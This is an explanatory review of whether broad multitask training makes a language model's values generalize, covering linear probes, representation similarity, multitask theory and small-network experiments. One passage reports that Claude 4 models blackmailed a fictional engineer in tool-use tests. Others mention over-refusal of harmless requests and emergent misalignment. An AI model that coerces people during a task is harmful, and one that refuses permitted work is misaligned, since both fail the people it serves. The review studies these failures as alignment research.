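# Does broad multitask training make a model's values generalize more reliably?

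## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that learns from examples to produce text. The network is a very large set of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Developers first train the model to predict text of every kind, then train it further to act as an assistant and try to instil tendencies such as honesty or the refusal of dangerous requests. Here, a value means a trained-in tendency of this kind. Researchers measure a value by what the model does in situations that test it, so the term does not imply conviction or inner experience.

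No set of training examples covers every situation in which people will use a model, so a value taught on some cases has to generalize to others. Some of these will differ in kind from the training examples, and researchers call them out-of-distribution. Training on many tasks is one proposed way to make values generalize. It may lead a network to build internal features that several tasks share, instead of the single-purpose features it might build if trained on one task. If honesty in a medical conversation and honesty about a failed computer program depend on the same feature, training one should strengthen the other. A fault trained into that feature would presumably affect both.

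### Stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network text, have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust the strengths of its connections, called weights, to improve its predictions. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining a family of models of the same name on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" them on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The developers published the data and code for every stage.

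Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant, usually by some mixture of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, while the older reinforcement learning from human feedback normally uses a separate reward model in place of human judgement. In reinforcement learning generally, the model writes its own responses, each response gets a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of response that score higher more likely. For mathematics or programming, the reward can come from a simple rule that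 checks the answer.

Every large language model has had very broad training before anyone tries to teach it a value. When researchers compare a broadly trained language model with a "narrowly" trained one, they are therefore nearly always comparing two kinds of post-training on the same broad base. Post-training is the smaller part of the work (about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues count for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model), and its breadth is the easiest for developers to vary. Researchers who build small networks from scratch can vary breadth from the start. Their results are cleaner, but no developer of a large assistant works under those conditions.

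### Kinds of breadth

Broad training can mean training on more tasks. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small networks on up to seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. All seven tasks used the same 5,075 real cities, so adding tasks did not broaden the subject matter.

Breadth can also mean more subject domains, as when honesty training covers medicine and law as well as software, or more formats. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests where the models could act through software tools. They attributed the behavior mainly to a gap in the safety training, which covered a wide range of topics but consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools.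 Measuring breadth by topic alone would have missed that gap.

Language is another dimension of format, and narrow training seems to do less harm there. Models that learn a task in one language often improve on it in others too, which *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) traces to models representing related languages similarly. A finding about breadth in one dimension may not hold in another.

The number of values a model is trained on is a separate kind of breadth. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained some models on a single value each and others on sets of six. A model could learn one value across a hundred domains or six values in one format, and both could loosely be called broad training. Broader training sets are also often bigger, so unless experimenters hold the number of examples fixed, an apparent benefit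 of breadth may come from the larger amount of data.

### What reliable generalization would look like

To measure a value, researchers need situations in which it makes a difference. Liu and colleagues use short scenarios with two possible actions, one that fits the value and one that fits a competing value. A model's alignment score for a value is the share of scenarios in which it chooses the action that fits that value. They then train the model on some other value and measure how much the score changes. If it rises from *a* to *a′*, the transfer score is (*a′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), the fraction of the remaining gap to 1 that training closed. If it falls, they divide by *a* instead. For example, if a model chooses the honest action in 60% of scenarios before training on humility and 80% after, the transfer score is 0.5. A fall from 60% to 30% would give a score of −0.5.

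A positive transfer score is not enough to show that values generalize reliably. The behaviour should first appear in settings that were left out of training and are substantially different from it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of invented dilemmas built like their own test. Misbehaviour on the test fell, but a separate set of automated audits showed no matching improvement, so the test alone would have made a narrow improvement look general.

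The behaviour should also be absent in cases that do not call for it. A model that refuses every request passes any test of refusing dangerous ones, but it is useless. A milder and more common fault is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A study cannot detect either fault if it reports only how often good behaviour occurs in the cases that call for it.

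The value should also survive pressure and further training. Liu and colleagues apply pressure by inserting a reply that violates the value into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and then checking whether the model continues to violate the value or returns to it. Further training matters because developers rarely stop after safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found in their experiments that improvements from one stage remained after a later round of reinforcement learning.

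A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. It might apply a value to every new topic but drop it under slight pressure, or keep it under pressure in chat but never apply it when using tools.

### Representations, features and directions

The case for broad training depends on how a network represents its input. A network processes input in layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. The activations for a given input are the network's representation of that input. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own response, that the representation encodes. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough to show the idea. Here are invented activations for four statements in two toy networks.

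| Statement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Two plus two is four | (3, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Two plus two is five | (1, 4) | (2, 3) |

In network A, the first number is high for true statements and low for false ones, whatever the topic, and the second number encodes the topic. Truth and topic are features, and each has its own direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which the feature grows or shrinks. Because the two features vary independently, the representation is abstract, and a rule learned on some cases also works on new ones.

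A linear probe is such a rule. Researchers train this simple classifier on a network's activations to test whether they can read a property from them. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and checks the total. A probe trained on the two Paris sentences could learn to compute "first number minus 2" and classify a sentence as true if the result is positive. This probe also classifies the arithmetic correctly in network A, but it gives zero for both sums in network B, which encodes arithmetical truth along the second number. Network B still encodes whether each statement is true, but it does so differently for each topic.

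Probes of this kind work on real models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have looked for the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%.

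A probe can succeed on information that later layers never use, including what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the formation of a representation from its use. A probe gives evidence of formation, but to test use, researchers have to change the activations along a direction and check whether the output changes to match. When Anthropic researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text shifted towards the bridge. Probes alone cannot establish that a feature is shared between tasks, because a shared feature is one that the network uses in more than one task.

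### Measuring similarity

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The truth directions for geography and arithmetic have a cosine similarity of 1 in network A and 0 in network B.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) to this field. CKA compares whole representations by calculating how similar every pair of examples is within each network, then comparing the two tables of similarities. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the examples form the same pattern in both networks apart from rotation and overall scale.

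Two networks can have a high CKA and still differ in whether they have a direction for truth that works across topics. Of the two toy networks, only network A has such a direction, yet their CKA is about 0.81 because both place geography far from arithmetic and that large difference dominates the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that raw scores can also be well above zero for unrelated representations when layers are wide and examples are few. Low scores can also mislead. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that learned to score low on CKA against one another while their outputs stayed very similar.

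### From breadth to good behaviour in three links

Broad training can make values more reliable through shared features only if three things are true. The training has to produce shared features. Those features have to cause transfer, which is a change in behaviour on kinds of cases that training did not include. And the behaviour that transfers has to be good.

Park's experiment shows that training on several tasks can produce shared representations without guaranteeing that later training on one task transfers to the others. Networks that had learned two or three tasks each had more similar representations than networks that had learned one, even when they had no task in common, and in several layers the average CKA levelled off at around 0.85. Park then took a network that had learned all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, mainly through questions of a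 single type. When the questions were about angles, the network also improved at all the other tasks for the new cities, but when they were about distance, it learned only to give distances. Park hypothesizes that a network can use a common map to compute answers while the updates from new training bypass that map. These were small networks in an artificial world, so the result is weak evidence about how often transfer fails in this way in a large assistant.

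In actual language models, similarity between the internal representations of two values seems to predict transfer between them, but only loosely. Liu and colleagues tested how well the cosine similarity of these representations predicts the transfer score. Their best methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Part of the shortfall arises because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on humility may improve honesty more than training on honesty improves humility. Even so, a symmetric measure could have reached about 0.89.

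Transfer can spread good or bad values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended character, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. They found that the models could end up with different values. Transfer is harmful in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad misbehaviour.

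Broader safety training may also improve behaviour without any shared feature, simply because it covers more situations. The tool-use gap that Kutasov and colleagues found fits this explanation about as well as it fits the shared-feature one, and better scores after broader training would not distinguish the two. Weakening one internal direction could help test them. If that damaged the good behaviour in both trained and untrained settings, coverage alone would be a poor explanation.

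## Why learning many tasks can force a network to share features

Researchers had reason to expect shared features long before large language models existed. In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation*, Caruana (1994) argued that a network learns related tasks better together, because each task acts as an inductive bias for the others. An inductive bias is whatever makes a network settle on one solution when several fit the training examples equally well.

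In a simple multitask network, each task has its own output, but all the outputs use the same hidden layer, which sits between input and output. Backpropagation, the usual training method, traces each output's error back through the network and adjusts the weights that contributed to it, so training on every task changes the same hidden layer. Suppose two tasks both depend on quantities A and B, which the input gives in binary code. A network trained on only one of the tasks might find a shortcut that happens to work on its examples. That shortcut is unlikely to work for the other task, whereas decoding A and B helps with both, so joint training favours learning to decode them.

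Caruana also found that joint training improved generalization on real problems. The argument is a reason to expect some sharing between related tasks, but it doesn't show how many tasks are enough or what form the shared features take.

### Abstract representations in small networks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, used inputs that depended on five continuous hidden factors, like the colour and shape of a berry. One network scrambled the factors into a representation with about 190 effective dimensions. A linear classifier could still learn to answer yes/no questions about the factors from this representation, but what it learned in one half of the factor space carried over poorly to the other half. Johnston and Fusi then trained a second network to answer several such questions at once, each dividing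 the factor space with a flat boundary placed at random.

When the second network learned only one task, its representation collapsed onto a line that held little beyond the answer. It recovered more of the factors when it learned more tasks. With eight tasks, a classifier trained on a new question in one half of the space was more than 90% accurate in the other half. A stricter test used linear regression to estimate a factor's exact value, again in the untrained half. With nine tasks, the regression's *r*² exceeded 0.8 (1 is perfect), even though the network had learned only from yes/no answers.

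A linear readout could already answer every question from the scrambled format, so the network didn't have to change it. Johnston and Fusi attribute the change to the small number of dimensions along which the answers vary. Answers to many linear questions about five factors are correlated, and they vary mainly along five dimensions however many questions there are. Training strengthens a part of the representation with about five dimensions, or with one dimension per task if there are fewer than five tasks.

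The kind of task also mattered. When Johnston and Fusi divided the factor space into a grid and randomly assigned "yes" or "no" to each cell, the answers to different tasks had little in common, and the abstract representation did not appear. But a network that learned 15 linear tasks alongside more than 45 grid tasks still had a strongly abstract representation, though a somewhat weaker one. Tasks that each applied to only part of the factor space also worked, but the network needed 14 of them to pass both thresholds. This is mildly encouraging for values, because a single training example usually demonstrates a value in only one domain.

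### From accurate answers to hidden factors

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that under certain conditions a network has to encode the hidden factors behind its inputs. In their setting, *D* hidden factors form a point *x*. The network receives *t* observations of *x*, each with random noise of standard deviation *σ*. These observations reach the network through a fixed transformation that may be highly nonlinear but always maps different observations to different inputs.

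Each task asks on which side of a flat boundary *x* lies. A boundary has a normal *c*, the direction perpendicular to it, and an offset *b*. The answer is yes if *c*·*x* is greater than *b*, where *c*·*x* means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. An optimal network outputs, for every task, the exact probability that the answer is yes given the observations. The proof then runs as follows:

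1. With the disguise removed, the average of the observations, *μ*, holds everything they reveal about *x*. The remaining uncertainty is a bell curve around *μ* with standard deviation *σ*/√*t* in every direction.
2. For each task, the correct probability depends only on the signed distance *k* from *μ* to the boundary. It equals Φ(*k*√*t*/*σ*), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The probability is one half on the boundary and approaches 0 or 1 far from it.
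3. Because Φ always rises, each probability corresponds to exactly one distance, *k* = (*σ*/√*t*)Φ⁻¹(probability).
4. Distances to enough boundaries fix the position of *μ*, much as distances to several phone masts fix the position of a phone. If the rows of a matrix *C* are the normals, then *Cμ* = *k* + *b*, and least squares gives *μ* = (*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹*C*ᵀ(*k* + *b*).
5. The network computes its outputs from its hidden activations, so those activations must contain *μ*. Networks usually turn activations into probabilities with an S-shaped function very close to Φ. The two nearly cancel, which leaves a formula for *μ* that is approximately linear in the activations.

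So a network that answers well enough encodes the factors linearly, even though nobody trained it to output them. If the boundaries are random and the tasks greatly outnumber the factors, the directions for different factors also become perpendicular.

### A worked example with two factors

Suppose *μ* is (0.3, −0.2), all offsets are zero, and *σ*/√*t* is 0.2. Three tasks have the normals shown here. The proof uses normals of length 1, but (1, 1) has length √2, so its projection of 0.1 corresponds to a distance of about 0.07.

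| Normal | Projection *c*·*μ* | Distance to boundary | Optimal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| (0, 1) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

Anyone who knows the boundaries and the noise level can recover the projections from the three outputs. Least squares then gives two equations, 2*μ*₁ + *μ*₂ = 0.4 and *μ*₁ + 2*μ*₂ = −0.1, whose solution is the original point (0.3, −0.2).

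Two tasks would have been enough here, but the third makes the result less sensitive to mistakes. If the first output were slightly too high and implied a projection of 0.36, the first two tasks alone would give (0.36, −0.2). All three together would give (0.34, −0.22), which is closer to the truth.

If we replace the three tasks with two whose normals are (1, 0) and (2, 0), their projections are 0.3 and 0.6. Every point whose first factor is 0.3 fits both tasks, so the second factor could be anything. Adding a hundred more tasks along the same direction, whatever their offsets, would determine the first factor more precisely but leave the second unknown. The number of tasks matters only because fewer than *D* of them cannot span *D* dimensions. A developer who adds tasks that all test the same distinction therefore doesn't add the breadth that the theorem requires.

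### Why the theorem needs noise and near-optimal answers

Without noise, a perfect network would output exactly 1 for any point inside the boundary, whether near it or far from it, so the output would lose the distance information that step 3 needs. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which updates its state with each observation, on noiseless input and found that it did not form the two-dimensional map that noisy training produced. Adding more noise in training improved generalization, even though accuracy on the training tasks fell to the low 90s in percent. With the extra noise, training on three tasks worked as well as training on about twelve had before. This proof requires noise, but Johnston and Fusi got abstract representations from noise-free inputs.

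Optimality matters because the proof uses the network's output probabilities to calculate distances. A network could choose the right side of every boundary and still output 0.99 where it should output 0.64, and the recovered point would then be wrong. The theorem allows for some error. If the errors on different tasks are independent and average zero, the error in the recovered point shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(number of tasks).

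The experiments agreed well with the theory. For two factors, Vafidis and colleagues trained a linear decoder on three quadrants of the factor space and tested it on the fourth. The median *r*² was 0.96, against 0.97 when training covered all four. With more factors, performance was poor until there were at least as many tasks as factors. From that point on, small transformers, which have the same type of architecture as large language models, were almost perfect, while recurrent networks improved more gradually.

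The theorem also assumes that the network answers all the tasks from the same hidden state. When Vafidis and colleagues instead trained a network on two tasks one at a time, with an extra input indicating the current task, it built a separate representation for each, and a decoder could no longer recover the two factors. The theorem may therefore not apply to the way people use an assistant, since a prompt normally specifies one task. Vafidis and colleagues reply that competence at many tasks is enough, however the network acquired it, and they suggest that the pretraining of language models roughly fits their framework. Predicting the next token does mean outputting probabilities for every possible token from one state, but they did not test the suggestion on a large language model.

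### Diversity as a matter of degree

In the worked example the tasks either span the factor space or do not. Real training tasks may span it barely, with many tasks along some directions and hardly any along others. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, put a number on this. They consider *t* training tasks with *n* examples each. A learner fits one shared representation to all of them, freezes it, and then learns a new task from *m* examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most

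(1/*ν*)·√((*C*(*H*) + *t*·*C*(*F*))/(*nt*)) + √(*C*(*F*)/*m*).

*C*(*H*) is the complexity of the shared representation, and *C*(*F*) is the usually much smaller complexity of the part specific to each task. The first term covers error in the shared representation and shrinks as training data accumulate. The second covers error in learning the new task with that representation. Learning the new task alone would require learning both parts from *m* examples, with a bound of about √((*C*(*H*) + *C*(*F*))/*m*).

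When each task is a linear function of the shared representation, the diversity of the tasks, *ν*, is the average squared projection of the task vectors onto the direction they cover least. For (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), *ν* is 1/3, and for (1, 0) and (2, 0) it is 0, which makes the bound infinite. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) span the plane, but their diversity is only about 0.0025.

Such differences can outweigh a great deal of data. Suppose there are 100 training tasks with 100,000 examples each, the shared complexity is 10,000, the task-specific complexity is 10, and the new task has 1,000 examples. With *ν* at 1/3, the bound is about 0.2, compared with 3.2 for learning the new task alone. With *ν* at 0.0025, it is above 13, which is too high to give a useful guarantee. These figures omit the bound's constants, so they are only good for comparison. A high bound does not prove that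 transfer will fail, but if no training task depends on some part of the representation, the training data cannot determine what that part should be.

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the tasks share a representation and that the learner's class of models contains it. Their result is about how much data it takes to find that representation, so it does not establish that a language model's tasks share one. They also assume that inputs come from the same distribution in every task. The bound therefore does not cover changes in the inputs, such as when a model trained in chat starts to use software tools, and values often have to carry over across such changes.

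### Which representation training reaches

Encoding a property linearly is weaker than encoding it abstractly. In network B, the toy network whose truth directions differed between geography and arithmetic, the rule "first number plus a quarter of the second, minus 3" gives a positive result for both true statements and a negative one for both false statements. This single linear rule works for both topics, but a probe trained only on the Paris sentences does not find it. The tests on held-out quadrants are therefore very important to the case made by Vafidis and colleagues, because their theorem ensures only that a linear readout exists, while the tests show that training on part of the space can find one that works elsewhere.

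*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) closed this gap for a simple case. It proved that a network with one hidden layer is abstract at every global minimum of its training objective, meaning every setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. The objective has to include a penalty on large weights, because otherwise every network that answered perfectly would count as a minimum, including some that are not abstract. The proof also assumes that the labels are exactly the hidden factors, that each factor has two values, and that every combination of values is equally common. Real training data seldom meet these assumptions, and training may stop before it reaches a global minimum.

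In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved the course of training exactly for a linear network and two concepts, shape and colour. Their measure of abstraction, *α*, is the cosine similarity between the direction from circle to square among red objects and the same direction among blue ones. *α* largely determines whether a probe trained on one colour transfers to the other. If the two shapes lie four standard deviations apart, their formula implies that a shape probe trained on red objects misclassifies about 2% of blue ones when *α* is 1, 16% when it is 0.5, and half when it is 0.

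The final value of *α* depends on how strongly shape and colour interact. Some of the variation in the data depends on shape alone, and some depends on the combination, such as whatever sets red squares and blue circles apart from the other two kinds. Let *r* be the strength of the combined part divided by that of the shape part, measured as *r*ₓ in the inputs and *r*ᵧ in the targets. Training then ends at

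*α* = (1 − √(*r*ₓ*r*ᵧ))/(1 + √(*r*ₓ*r*ᵧ)).

If *r*ₓ is 1 and the targets have no interaction, *α* is 1. Raising *r*ᵧ to only 0.25 lowers *α* to 1/3. Separate yes/no labels for each factor have no interaction, which is why the simpler theories predict perfect abstraction. Next-token prediction can have a lot of interaction, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a language model may need inputs in which the concepts are already fairly distinct.

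When the shape part dominates and training starts from very small weights, *α* climbs almost to 1 and can stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value. Two models trained on the same data could therefore differ in abstraction because one stopped training earlier. Greater depth helps if the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

These solutions assume symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Small image-recognition networks, which violate these assumptions, still showed the predicted effects of depth and starting weights. The theory also predicts that common nonlinear functions inside a network weaken abstraction. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, replacing one such function with a linear one increased abstraction for all 18 concepts tested, which were vocabulary differences between languages such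 as English and Spanish. Probe accuracy on new cases rose by only about one percentage point on average.

### From hidden factors to values

All these results start from factors that someone has already defined. Nobody has a list of factors for honesty or harmlessness, so a developer cannot compare the number of training tasks with *D* or check whether the tasks span the space. Values also may not be linear factors. Whether a model should refuse a chemistry question can depend on the combination of substance and apparent purpose, when neither would settle it alone. If a value consists mostly of such combinations, it is closer to Johnston and Fusi's grid tasks than to their linear ones, and broad training gives much less reason to expect the network to represent it as a single direction. Vafidis and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes separable factors and that some problems do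 not have them.

A model may encode a value-related factor perfectly and still not act on it. For example, predicting text by both honest and dishonest writers could reward a model for representing whether a statement is true, but it doesn't require the model to tell the truth. Later training may also fail to use a shared representation, as happened with Park's city-map networks.

Real models also fall short of optimal answers, and the effect depends on the kind of error. If a model were overconfident by the same factor on every task, the recovered map would be stretched but keep its directions, whereas overconfidence in only a few domains would distort it. The reassuring result for imperfect networks requires errors that are independent across tasks. But a language model's tasks share training data and human raters, so they probably also share mistakes that adding more tasks of the same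 kind would not average out.

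## When trained networks share features and when they do not

Researchers can test the first link, from broad training to shared features, without relying on the theorems' assumptions. They train networks on different numbers of tasks and compare the networks' representations.

### The multitask scaling hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different designs and training data are converging on one statistical model of the world. Under its multitask scaling hypothesis, one proposed cause is that fewer representations can support *N* tasks than can support a smaller number *M*, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer solutions available. Vafidis and colleagues offer their theorem as a new perspective on this convergence.

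The premise that fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows is close to a logical truth, because any representation that supports ten tasks also supports any five of them. But the representations that remain need not resemble each other. There is also no reason to expect two networks trained on entirely different tasks to learn similar representations unless those tasks depend on the same underlying facts. Huh and colleagues accept this limit, and give the example of a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane.

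The evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is mostly correlational. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of the test tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also agreed more with vision models about which items were nearest neighbours, although agreement reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. More capable models also tend to be larger, and size alone can raise similarity scores. For example, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

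*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for chance similarity by shuffling which inputs correspond, repeating the whole search many times, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produce. Most of the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA then disappeared, but the overlap between models' nearest neighbours remained. With ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, chance overlap is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 would be weak but real. Large models seem to be much more alike in which inputs they represent as similar than in how they arrange inputs overall.

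### Seven tasks on one map

Park tested the hypothesis in small transformers, varying the number of tasks while keeping the design the same. The training data consisted of questions and answers about 5,075 cities, each identified by a random number, and did not include the cities' coordinates.

| Task | Form of answer | Arrangement of cities after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Number | Threads |
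| Area of a triangle | Number | Arcs |
| Angle formed by three cities | Number | Often a sheet |
| Perimeter of a polygon | Number | Often a sheet |
| Compass direction | One of eight | Regional clusters |
| Whether a city lies inside a group of others | True or false | Diffuse |
| Whether two line segments cross | True or false | None (training failed) |

Narrow training was enough for a network to encode the map, since linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from all six kinds of network that learned their task. Johnston and Fusi's one-task networks, by contrast, kept little beyond the answer to one yes/no question. The difference is probably that Park's distance task counts as one task but already contains many of the separate questions the theory requires, because distances to several other cities fix a city's position.

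Training on more tasks made the networks' representations of the map more alike. In the fifth of six layers, CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, was as low as 0.48 for networks trained on different single tasks but always above 0.84 for networks trained on different pairs of tasks. Among networks with no task in common, similarity levelled off after two tasks in layers four to six but kept rising with a third task in layer three. Adding tasks also increased the similarity between networks that learned the same tasks from different random starting weights.

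These results support the multitask scaling hypothesis more directly than the comparison of existing models does. Every network had the same width, and Park compared matching layers, so the size effects that inflate other comparisons cannot explain the rise. Longer training cannot explain it either, because every run processed 42 million examples. But Park generated a million examples per task, so a one-task network saw each of its examples 42 times, while a three-task network saw three million different examples 14 times each. Training a one-task network on three million different examples would show whether task variety matters separately from example variety.

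The case for broad training also needs tasks to share features within one network, which high similarity between two networks does not show. Park has some evidence of this sharing. In networks trained on several tasks, the representation of a city was almost the same whichever task the question named. No network learned the crossing task alone, but networks could learn it alongside any one of the other six tasks. Park suggests that the companion task supplies coordinates that the crossing task can use. A shared feature plausibly made the new ability possible, although altering the coordinates inside the network would test this more directly.

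### New cities and divergent tasks

The second half of the study tested whether a common map also makes new learning spread across tasks. Park taught the seven-task network about the invented Atlantic cities using 100,000 questions of one type, mixed with some of the original questions so that the network would not forget the old cities. Park then scored every task on the new cities from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (as good as on ordinary cities).

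Angle and distance questions were the two extremes, and the other types fell in between. The pattern partly followed the CKA scores from the one-task networks. Teaching the seven-task network about new cities through one task was more likely to help with another if the two tasks had led separate networks to similar representations. That is strange, because the seven-task network had a single map for both tasks. Park calls a task "divergent" if a network trained on it alone forms an unusual representation, and distance was the clear example.

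Fine-tuning on two types of question at once gave a more worrying result. If the two sets of data do not conflict, training on both should give a score on each task at least as high as the better of the two separate trainings. For example, if angle questions alone bring the score for compass directions to 0.8 and distance questions alone bring it to 0.1, the expected score after training on both is 0.8. Park tried all 21 pairs, and the marked shortfalls all occurred in pairs that included distance. Adding correct information about distances made the network worse at using the new cities.

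To investigate why, Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from the network's representations of ordinary cities, then applied it to the invented ones. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distance questions, so the network had apparently stored the invented cities off the common map. A network trained on the invented cities from the start placed them correctly, so their location was not the cause. The problem with distance questions also occurred in a network with about four times as many parameters.

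These results fit Park's hypothesis that some updates bypass the common map. This is a serious complication for a developer who hopes to teach a value in one setting and have it appear in others, because finding a shared feature in the model would not guarantee that the next round of training acts on it. How often this happens is unclear. The study has only one strongly divergent task, does not identify what makes it divergent, and finds that divergence correlates with poor transfer without testing whether one causes the other.

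### How tasks connect and how a network meets them

In Park's world, every task used the same cities. An assistant's training tasks may overlap much less. Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) studied the effect of lower overlap in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*. Each of their tasks combined a property to look at, such as colour, with a finger to respond with, so four properties and four fingers gave 16 possible tasks. They trained networks on some of these tasks and tested them on new combinations of the same properties and fingers.

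Plain networks trained on eight tasks got about 44% of trials right in the new tasks, and those trained on twelve got 66%. Each extra task also added 5,000 examples, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data. A second comparison kept the number of tasks at eight and varied only how they connected. If colour and shape always go with the index and middle fingers, for example, and size and orientation always go with the other two, the set is disconnected because no chain of shared parts links colour to the ring finger.

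Plain networks scored 38–43% on new combinations after training on connected sets, but no more than 16% after training on disconnected ones. Guessing would give 12.5%. Networks with extra attention layers, which use the task's cues to select what information passes through, did much better. Their best result was 93% after eight well-connected tasks and 95% after twelve. If assistants behave similarly, teaching honesty only in chat and caution only in tool use would be a poor way to get honest tool use, even with many examples of each.

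How a network is given its tasks can matter as much as which tasks it is given. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of model trained on the same thousands of image tasks, such as recognizing fabric items or small animals. The multitask model had a separate output for each task, so the task was always fixed in advance. The meta-learning model had to infer the task from a short series of images with feedback. Both models could adjust the image features only through one linear transformation.

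The meta-learner's features predicted human judgements better in most comparisons, including a test based on 4.6 million choices of the odd one out among three images. They also predicted activity better in every high-level visual brain region the researchers tested. Resemblance to humans is only indirect evidence about transfer, but the study shows that two models with equally broad training can end up with different representations. Tasks about textures and object parts produced less human-like features than tasks about whole categories, at least on the behavioural tests.

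### When tasks interfere

Negative transfer occurs when learning one task makes a network worse at another. A common explanation is that the tasks have conflicting gradients. A task's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the task's error rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 1) for task A and (−1, 1) for task B. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives −1, and a negative result means the tasks conflict. Subtracting 0.1 times A's gradient from the weights lowers A's error by about 0.5 but raises B's by about 0.1.

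Training on both tasks together can reduce the conflict. The combined gradient is (1, 2), and a step of the same size lowers A's error by 0.4 and B's by 0.1, though each task improves less than it would alone. Joint training can still hurt one task if the other's gradient is much larger. If A's gradient were three times as large, at (6, 3), the combined step would raise B's error by 0.1. Broad training can therefore worsen performance on a task with weak or rare training signals, even when one set of weights could serve every task well.

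Interference tends to be worst between tasks that partly overlap, according to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, because unrelated tasks can use separate parts of the network and very similar tasks need the same changes. Their own results fit this. In plain networks, tighter connections between the first set of tasks did not improve generalization and made the network forget more of that set when it learned a second one. Attention-based networks generally gained from tighter connections and forgot little. Refusing dangerous requests and helping with similar-looking harmless ones may partly overlap in this way, because they share much of their processing but require opposite responses.

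Gradient conflict may also have contributed to the harm from Park's distance task, but the experiments do not identify the mechanism. The distance questions never contradicted the others, and the model could have used the common map to answer all of them.

### The same outputs from fractured features

According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, having to perform many tasks narrows the set of representations a network can use. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that good performance constrains a network's internals this much. They propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept through several disconnected pieces, each of which works in a different context. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other, as when changing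 a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background.

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every possible input. Users of the website Picbreeder had produced the skull by breeding pictures, repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers built a second network with the same layout, gave it random weights, and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The two networks' outputs look identical.

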